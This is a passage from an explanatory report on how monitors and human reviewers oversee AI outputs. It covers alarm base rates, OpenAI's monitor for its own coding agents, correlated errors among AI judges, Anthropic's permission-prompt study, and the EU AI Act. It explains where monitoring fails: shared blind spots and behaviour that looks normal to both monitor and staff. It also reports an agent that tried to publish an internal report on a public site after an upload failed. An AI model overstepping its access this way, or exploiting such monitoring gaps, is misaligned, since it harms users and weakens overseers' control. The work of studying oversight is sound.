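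The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method still did better than a simpler one, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the top ten and gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time. It seems good enough to warn a developer of trouble, but less reliable when its forecast is reassuring.

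Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so in most of these tests Jones and colleagues also calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. Their forecasts were still accurate in a smaller experiment with repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues later replaced the fixed-sentence calculation with their importance-sampling estimates, and used 30 percent of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70 percent. The predictions were close, but they covered a set little more than twice the size of the sample, while Jones and colleagues had made forecasts for sets up to a thousand times larger than their samples.

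Nobody has checked such forecasts at the scale of a real deployment. Forecasting one day of the invented service from 1,000 test requests means extending the line by a factor of 10,000. The method also assumes that users send the same mix of requests as the testers, which matters because the choice of prompts can change the estimate substantially. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found this when estimating how often 12 models use extreme amounts of computing resources. Jones and colleagues did not test their method against people who adapt their requests to the model.

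A person or a program also has to decide which sampled outputs are harmful. A test of 1,000 requests with 100 answers each would take the invented service's reviewers five days, so researchers use keywords or an AI judge instead. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, it will flag about 1,000 in a million even when only one is harmful, and the estimated rate will be about 1,000 times too high. Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's outputs. People could recheck the flagged outputs in about five reviewer-days and discard the false alarms, but they would still miss the harmful outputs that the judge didn't flag.

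## Using automated checks to choose what people review

A monitor scores how likely each output is to be harmful. The operator sets a threshold. The system releases outputs that score below it, and either blocks the rest or sends them to a person. That person decides what happens to the output, and developers can also use the decision to retrain the monitor.

### Ten million answers, ten thousand flags

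Suppose the invented service adds a monitor with a 90 percent catch rate and a 0.1 percent false alarm rate. The monitor flags 9 of the day's 10 seriously harmful answers and about 10,000 of the 9,999,990 harmless ones. The 100 reviewers can read every flagged answer in about half their working time, but only about one in 1,100 is harmful.

This follows from a general formula. If p is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are really harmful is

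cp ÷ (cp + f(1 − p))

If 1 percent of answers were harmful, 90 percent of the same monitor's flags would be real. When only one answer in a million is harmful, almost all of its flags are false alarms. For half of the flags to be real at that rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 1.1 million.

The monitor still helps the reviewers catch far more harmful answers. If they recognise 80 percent of those they read, together they catch about 7 a day, compared with one every 62 days when they read at random. That 80 percent may be optimistic, because each reviewer would read 100 flagged answers a day and come across a harmful one only about every 11 days.

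The service can also hold each flagged answer until someone has read it, which prevents harm and makes only one user in 1,000 wait. Automatically rejecting all flagged answers would stop all 9 harmful ones and need no reviewers, but it would block 10,000 harmless answers a day.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The rates in this table are made up, but the pattern is typical.

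| Threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Harmful answers flagged per day | All flags per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 percent | 0.01 percent | 7 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Middle | 90 percent | 0.1 percent | 9 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Low | 97 percent | 1 percent | 9.7 | 100,000 | 500 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 9,000 flags, of which 2 are on harmful answers, or one in 4,500. Lowering it from middle to low adds another 90,000 flags, of which 0.7 are on harmful answers, or one in about 129,000. That rate is still better than reading at random, but the company would need five times as many reviewers as it has. Its 100 reviewers can handle a false alarm rate of at most 0.2 percent.

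### What the monitor lets through

At the middle threshold, the monitor misses one harmful answer a day. Reviewers who read only flagged answers can't tell whether it misses one or 1,000. If users started asking for a new kind of harmful answer that the monitor didn't recognise, the reviewers would still find 9 harmful answers a day. Retraining the monitor on their verdicts would not help much, because they would have judged only answers it had already flagged.

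The service's reviewers therefore also have to read a random sample of the unflagged answers, and they have time for about 10,000 a day. If they find no harmful answers in a day's sample, the rule of three implies only that fewer than about 3,000 a day are probably getting through. A month without finding any lowers that limit to 100 a day. Reviewers can use a sample of this size to detect that the monitor has broken down, but not to confirm that it catches 90 percent of harmful answers.

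The company can measure the monitor's catch rate much faster with planted examples. If it gives the monitor 1,000 answers it knows to be harmful, it can measure the rate to within about 2 percentage points. However, the result applies only to the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a working system of this kind in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, examined 99.9 percent of the traffic from coding agents used by the company's own staff. It had access to everything the agents saw and did, including their written reasoning. OpenAI said the more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

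Half an hour is a short detection delay compared with a monthly audit. It may be short enough to stop an agent partway through a long task, but not an action that takes effect at once. The monitor covers 99.9 percent of the traffic, while people read only the cases it passes on. The remaining traffic came mainly from custom or local set-ups, so it is not a random sample, and misbehaviour could be more common there.

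The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported, along with others they had not. This is useful evidence about its catch rate, because the employees did not rely on the monitor to find problems. But the comparison covers only behaviour that employees could notice, so it would not reveal anything an agent did that looked normal to both the employees and the monitor.

### Using the model's own confidence

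A cheaper way to choose outputs for review is to use the model's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so an operator can send reviewers the outputs where the model's chosen answer had a low probability.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tried this on 1,200 questions that members of parliament had put to British prime ministers. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted them into 21 policy topics under eight set-ups. For example, some set-ups left out the worked examples or asked the model to reason before answering. All eight matched the human coders' labels about equally often, between 68.2 and 70.3 percent of the time. Yorke then calculated that sending every output that scored below 0.99 to a person would mean reviewing between 0.9 and 41.0 percent of outputs, depending on the set-up.

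With the default set-up, the rule was moderately useful. It flagged 36 percent of the outputs, and Yorke's figures imply that these included about two thirds of the labels that differed from the human ones. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule flagged 0.9 percent of the outputs and caught less than 2 percent of the labels that differed.

The rule uses the probability at a single token, which may come before the final answer when the model writes out its reasoning, so this result doesn't show that reasoning makes a model overconfident. But an organisation that changed its prompt and kept its threshold would have lost almost all of its human review, and it could not have detected the loss from the model's overall accuracy.

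Operators can also send people the cases where several runs or models disagree. Yorke's eight set-ups disagreed on 24.3 percent of the questions. On another 191 questions, all eight gave the same label, but the human coders had chosen a different one. A reviewer who saw only the disagreements would have missed these 191, which make up about half of the default set-up's mismatches with the human labels. Some of the human labels are debatable, and Yorke does not assume that the model was wrong in every case. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that an error shared by every judge changes their average score without causing any disagreement.

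### AI reviewers of papers and code

Some automated checks write comments instead of giving a score, and people decide which comments to act on. AI reviewers of this kind took over much of the code review at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

Adding more AI reviewers finds more problems but also produces more text to read. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, Wu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 review 20 computer architecture papers in the role of several different reviewers, and compared its comments with people's comments on the same papers. Going from 4 AI reviewers to 10 raised the share of people's concerns that the AI also found from 72 to 85 percent. The number of AI comments per paper rose from 38 to 94, and the number of false alarms from 9 to 29.

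A false alarm in this study is an AI comment that matches nothing the human reviewers wrote, so some false alarms may be real problems that people missed. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, for which 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart. The scientists rated 60 percent of the criticisms from the best AI reviewer, based on GPT-5.2, as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 percent of those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer. However, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewers did.

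Ranking the comments can reduce how much people have to read. Wu grouped similar comments and ranked the groups higher if many AI reviewers had raised them and considered them serious. The top ten groups contained 56 percent of the human concerns that the AI had found, twice as many as ten groups picked at random.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined code review in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6 percent of AI suggestions, compared with 56.5 percent of human ones. Because the AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made only 25,673, each group contributed about 14,500 that developers adopted. But the AI reviewers also left developers with about 73,000 others to read and reject, compared with about 11,000 from people. A suggestion that wasn't adopted isn't necessarily wrong, because some developers may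 not have considered it. More than 85 percent of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended without a reply.

Projects are also less likely to accept code changes that only AI has reviewed. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) report that projects merged 45 percent of these changes, compared with 68 percent of those that only people had reviewed. They attribute the difference to noisy AI feedback, but the comparison can't establish that. Maintainers may have spent their time on the changes they already wanted and left the others to the AI reviewers.

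### Why a second check adds less than it seems to

How much a second monitor helps depends on how often it misses the same harmful outputs as the first. Suppose the invented service's monitor misses 10 percent of harmful outputs, and the service adds a second with the same catch rate and sends people everything that either one flags. If the two make their mistakes independently, 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent, get past both, and one harmful answer gets through every 10 days instead of every day. If they miss exactly the same answers, the second monitor adds nothing.

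Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If each monitor misses a share m of harmful answers, and their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this kind of correlation for AI judges that choose the better of two responses. The average was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. With m = 0.1 and r = 0.56, two monitors together miss 6 percent of harmful answers, so the service would still have a missed harmful answer about every 40 hours. Nobody has shown that monitors looking for rare harms have the same correlation as these judges, so 0.56 is only a rough guide.

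The second monitor also raises false alarms. If none of them overlap with the first monitor's, the flags double to 20,000 a day, the most the reviewers can read.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI models share errors. Two accurate models will often agree by chance, so a measure of their similarity has to correct for accuracy. For example, two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually do so on 91 percent, their similarity is 0.5, because 91 is halfway from 82 to 100. The paper's version of this measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer.

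Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after accounting for those models' accuracy. This is a concern when a company uses one of its models to monitor another. The study tested similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and it found a correlation without establishing its cause.

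Newer models show the same pattern. On one set of comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.20 among five small open models and 0.56 among the three leading ones. The leading models were right much more often, but when one of them was wrong, the others were likely to be wrong too.

Panels of judges therefore carry less information than their size suggests. Averaging n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r is about as reliable as averaging

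n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The three leading models count as 1.4 judges by this formula, and a panel of ten made from the five small models, each with two different prompts, counts as 3.5. However many judges join a panel, the result can't exceed 1 ÷ r.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when unanimous. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Some of the shared errors may be cases where people also disagree, but differences in difficulty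 explained little of the shortfall relative to independent judges.

Voting can also do clearly worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best model managed 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The operator of a monitoring system can catch some of the problems a majority vote would miss by sending an output to a person when any monitor flags it, though this produces more false alarms.

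Adding a weaker monitor can catch more harmful answers than adding a strong one if the weaker one makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. If the service's second monitor missed 30 percent of harmful answers instead of 10 percent, but had this lower correlation with the first, the two together would miss about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for two strong monitors. An OpenAI researcher involved in the company's monitoring has said that it runs several monitors, including older models, over each agent's work. But a weaker monitor would probably raise more false alarms, and the invented service's reviewers can handle only about 10,000 more flags a day, even if they stop sampling unflagged answers.

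## Why reviewers miss errors in front of them

The invented service's reviewers are assumed to catch 80 percent of the harmful answers they read. Real reviewers often approve harmful outputs they could have recognised. Their attention declines over a long session, they miss rare errors more often than common ones, and they tend to accept what an automated system suggests. A better AI system can make these problems worse, because it gives reviewers longer runs of harmless outputs and more reason to trust it.

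Psychologists call the ability to keep paying attention *vigilance*. The minds of people reviewing AI outputs can wander, even though they have more to look at than Bainbridge's plant operators. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search about 1,400 displays for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered.

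### Rare errors and the threshold for raising an alarm

In the best-known experiment on rare targets, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images somewhat like airport baggage scans. The searchers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare. Suppose each output gives a reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Harmless outputs score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so the groups overlap. The reviewer flags every output above some threshold. If p is the base rate, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is

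1 + ½ × ln((1 − p) ÷ p)

| Base rate | Best threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.0 | 84 percent | 16 percent |
| 10 percent | 2.1 | 46 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 1 percent | 3.3 | 10 percent | 0.05 percent |

The reviewer in the bottom row is as good at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones as the one in the top row, but misses 90 percent of the harmful ones. Missing that many makes sense only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missing a harmful output is 99 times worse than flagging a harmless one, the best threshold at a base rate of 1 percent is 1.0 again.

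Real people also raise their thresholds when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People raised their thresholds by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Many reviewers get no such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate how far their thresholds rise.

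Some misses happen because people give the wrong response, not because they fail to recognise the target. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), let half of their 20 participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Participants without the key missed 10 percent of targets when targets appeared in half of the displays, and 31 percent when they appeared in 2 percent. Those with the key missed 4 and 10 percent, respectively. Many had noticed the target but had already pressed the wrong button. Participants answered in under three seconds on average, so the task is closer to clicking through permission prompts than to reading a report.

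Mind wandering may also explain part of the effect. Dewis and colleagues could attribute most of the extra misses to it in most of their analyses, but their experiment relied on people's own reports of mind wandering and didn't test targets rarer than 10 percent. Someone who sometimes answers "nothing there" without really looking will miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, just like someone with a higher threshold, so those two rates alone can't easily separate the explanations.

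Expertise does not seem to protect reviewers from missing errors. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which expert readers of mammograms missed 30 percent of cancers in ordinary clinical work but 12 percent of the same cancers when cancers were common. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices.

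Most of the experiments used base rates between 2 and 5 percent, but only about one in 1,100 of the answers that the invented service's monitor flags is harmful. The closest evidence comes from a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92 percent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. If the service's reviewers did as badly, they would catch about 2 harmful answers a day instead of 7. Paid reviewers have more at stake than players of a game, so they may do better.

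### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests and to overlook evidence against it. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots said they would only have reduced the engine's power to idle.

People also miss problems that an automated system fails to point out. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that warned them of possible conflicts between aircraft. When it failed, far fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they worked without it. A programmer could similarly miss an error in a code change after an AI reviewer has found nothing wrong with it.

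Relying on a system that is nearly always right is usually sensible, but it becomes a bias when people stop looking at evidence that would show them the exceptions. A long record of correct outputs encourages people to stop looking. After the system fails, their trust drops and then slowly recovers. Working in a team doesn't necessarily help. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had missed.

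### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval with an automated check on the same commands. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user for permission before it acts. In auto mode, a monitor examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

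Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic's figures give this breakdown:

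| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding human approval to the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They stopped only 6, so the commands that got past the check were probably harder for people to recognise too. In a combined system, people might stop fewer than 6, because they might look less carefully at commands they knew the check had passed.

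The testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but the study can't separate the effects of tiredness, expecting another harmless command, and growing trust in the agent.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The 97 percent is weak evidence of carelessness on its own, since a careful user would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. There are clearer signs that users find the prompts tiresome. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users have used that mode or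 told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions to the computer).

Anthropic then examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and had a model grade the harm in each. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

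The controlled study is stronger evidence, but Anthropic was testing its own product while preparing to make auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects. People may be more careful with code they care about, but they may also be more absorbed in the work and in a hurry to get back to it. Most importantly, Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the check in this study, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

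Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. The study doesn't contradict this advice, because it tested routine prompts that came up during other work. Someone examining a single important change may do much better, but the study did not measure that.

### Remedies

One response is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions, such as approving one plan instead of 50 separate commands. This removes much of the repetition and makes harm less rare per decision. If one command in 10,000 is harmful, about one plan in 200 leads to a harmful command. Users reject 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of commands, which suggests that they engage more with plans. But nobody has shown that they catch more danger, and testing this would require planting dangerous plans as well as dangerous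 commands.

A reviewer also can't tell from a plan what an agent will do when something goes wrong. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. A person who had approved the original upload would have had no reason to expect Claude to try a public site.

Planted test errors have better experimental support. Airports in many countries already use them. Software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test, and records the result. Airports do this mainly to train screeners and measure their performance, but planted errors can also improve detection of real ones.

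In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added test displays with planted letters to searches for rare letters. In one experiment, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent without a significant increase in false alarms. In another, people searched for two letters but the tests contained only one, and detection of the other letter did not improve. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the tests drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the planted letter and did not make them inspect more of the display.

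A company that plants only dangerous medical advice may therefore not improve its reviewers' ability to spot fraud. Planted errors can also lead reviewers to raise more false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and other researchers tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

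*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) used a simplified simulation of breast screening to test whether planted targets could replace a second reader. One person searched each image and spent the time saved on images with planted targets. This produced more hits but also more false alarms than having two people search every image, with no convincing improvement in distinguishing images that contained targets from those that did not. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. But the groups were small, and the result shows only that planted targets were not clearly better than a second reader.

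The invented service could reasonably try planting harmful answers among the flagged ones. Each reviewer reads 100 flagged answers a day, which takes half the working time, and sees a real harmful one about every 11 days. Adding 11 planted answers a day would make about 10 percent of what each reviewer reads harmful, and would take 22 minutes. The service would also learn how often its reviewers catch the kinds of harm it planted, which it needs to know anyway. More false alarms would be tolerable, because each would block only one harmless answer.

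Workload caps are easy to justify but probably not enough. Stopping Anthropic's testers before their fiftieth prompt would have avoided the worst results, but even early in a session they approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Becker and colleagues list several measures that failed to eliminate the rare-target effect, including making people wait before answering and filming them while they search. Given Fleck and Mitroff's results, letting people take back a hasty approval looks more promising for quick decisions, but only if the system delays the action for a few seconds. Chen and Howe note that a chance to correct the answer did not reduce the effect in harder searches.

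The evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is mixed. In one study, people who understood how a system reached its conclusions adjusted their reliance on it and showed less automation bias. In another, more detail on the screen made people more likely to follow the system. An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Before relying on explanations, an organisation should test whether they help its reviewers catch more planted errors.

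### Article 14 and Green's objection

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses some of these problems. It requires companies that develop high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

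These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Being aware of the problem may not help reviewers much. Fleck and Mitroff told participants that targets would be rare and warned them not to answer "absent" automatically, yet those who couldn't correct their answers still missed 31 percent of the rarest targets. Their study tested the rare-target effect rather than automation bias, but the pilots' interviews also suggest that people can know the right response and still follow the machine.

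Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This protects against one person's lapse, but the evidence on second readers is inconclusive. Two people who both expect the system to be right may approve the same false match.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people can't do what these policies ask, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the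 public reviews the plan.

One reply to Green is that Article 14 already requires *effective* oversight and places the main design duty on the developer. On a strict reading, a company could not lawfully sell a high-risk system that people are unable to oversee. This reply works only if regulators require proof. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or require tests with planted errors, so a company might satisfy an inspector with a stop button and a training course.

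Another reply is that poor oversight is a reason to improve the reviewer's job rather than abandon it. Gaube and colleagues take this approach, asking whether overseers have the skill, authority and opportunity to intervene. Besides catching errors, people can hear appeals from those the system has treated unfairly and notice kinds of harm that nobody designed a check for. Green's proposal allows all of this, since he objects to relying on human oversight without evidence that it works.

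His evidence came mostly from tools that advise officials, before AI agents were widely used. Anthropic's results support his doubts about people who approve long runs of routine actions. They provide much less evidence about an official who decides a few cases a day and has time to read each file.

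## Judging work that is better or harder than the reviewer's own

A reviewer can read an output carefully and still approve a harmful error because she doesn't know enough to recognise it. An office manager, however well rested, may not know that a dose is ten times too high. Shorter shifts wouldn't help her, although they would help a pharmacist who misses the same overdose because she is tired.

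In the earlier example of a reviewer who flags outputs above a threshold, harmful outputs seemed 2 standard deviations more suspicious than harmless ones on average. If that reviewer accepts flagging 5 percent of harmless outputs, she catches 64 percent of harmful ones. If she knows less about the subject and the gap is only 0.5 standard deviations, she catches 13 percent while flagging the same share of harmless outputs. To catch 64 percent again, she would have to flag 44 percent of harmless outputs.

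When a reviewer misses an error, the result alone often can't show whether she read carelessly or couldn't recognise it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted into a paper. The other reviewers may have skimmed the passage, or read it closely and seen nothing wrong. An organisation can test which explanation applies to a reviewer by planting an error, pointing her to the passage and giving her plenty of time. If she still approves it, more attention won't help.

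### Professionals working with stronger models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested how much people gain from AI models of different strengths. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part, most recruited through the research platform Prolific. About 90 percent of applicants failed the screening, and 79 percent of the final group had at least three years of experience. Participants did tasks from their own profession, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts. The tasks took 26 minutes on average.

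Merali randomly gave each participant either no AI or a chatbot based on one of 13 models. Graders with over five years of experience in the field marked the work out of 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if it scored 5 or more. Merali also had the models do some of the tasks alone, and the graders marked those answers by the same standard. This comparison covers only analysis and writing tasks that needed no other software.

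| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weakest models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with the weakest models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to 6 |
| People with the strongest models | about 4.3 |

Training a model with ten times as much computing power raised the model's own grade by about half a point but had no detectable effect on the grades of people who used it. Merali concludes that people improved the weak models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse.

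The second half of that conclusion goes further than the design allows. Participants did the task with a chatbot at hand rather than reviewing a finished draft, and some may have asked it for only part of the work. Any who did never had the better answer, so they could not have spoiled it. Giving people complete answers to edit or approve would separate the two explanations. Either way, participants did not get the best available work out of the strongest models, even though half of their possible pay depended on quality.

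### Combining people and AI in other experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, much as a reviewer does. People with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI.

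The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks and found both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent | 73 percent | 69 percent |
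| Classifying images of birds | 81 percent | 73 percent | 90 percent |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it do so in the wrong cases. They did not test this explanation, but it fits Merali's results and Bainbridge's old objection to asking people to approve decisions they could not have made.

The same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using almost entirely new studies. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers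 checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the shortfall is unlikely to be specific to older systems, because it appeared in two separate sets of studies.

In theory, an organisation could improve accuracy by asking people only about the outputs the AI gets wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public. The questions covered factual knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. The AI was right 68.9 percent of the time, and a majority vote of the people was right 49.9 percent of the time. Sending people the questions on which the AI was least confident raised accuracy to 69.3 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant.

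People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have gained up to 8.9 points. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance. When Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers to difficult questions, people improved mainly where the AI was already right. The participants were not experts, so specialists might have caught more of the AI's mistakes.

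A large trial with expert reviewers found little effect, but it tested a narrower kind of AI help. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Deng and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to one of two rules. One banned AI, and the other allowed it for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for judging papers. The acceptance rates were 27.0 and 26.5 percent, respectively. In a follow-up survey, many reviewers admitted breaking their rule, which would also have made the two groups more alike.

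### Losing the skill to review

Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use may also apply to people who only review AI outputs. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. To notice that a clause is missing, a lawyer needs a feel for contracts that comes from drafting hundreds of them. As AI improves, the lawyer drafts less, and the remaining mistakes may become harder to spot.

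The argument is plausible, but the piece doesn't measure whether reviewers lose skill. A survey in *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who said AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to score lower on seven reasoning questions. The correlation was −0.36, which accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in scores. The survey can't show that AI caused the difference, since people who already found such problems hard may have been quicker to lose patience. It also tested general reasoning, not the ability to review.

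A company could measure the loss directly by testing its reviewers on planted errors when they start and again a year later, and comparing those who only review with those who still do some of the work themselves. Like Bainbridge, the opinion piece recommends regular practice. One day a month would take about 5 percent of reviewers' time. Practice could preserve reviewers' existing skills but would not bring them up to the level of a model that is better than they ever were.

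Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the studies in the first meta-analysis and finds tentative evidence of better results where participants learned the correct answer afterwards. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback and with losses when they did not, which may partly account for the mixed evidence on explanations. Unfortunately, the invented service would rarely learn what happened after a user followed its advice.

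### Critiques written by AI

Reviewers who can't tell whether an answer is right may reward whatever sounds right, so training a model on their approval can make its wrong answers more convincing to them. Scalable oversight methods are meant to give reviewers a better basis for judging.

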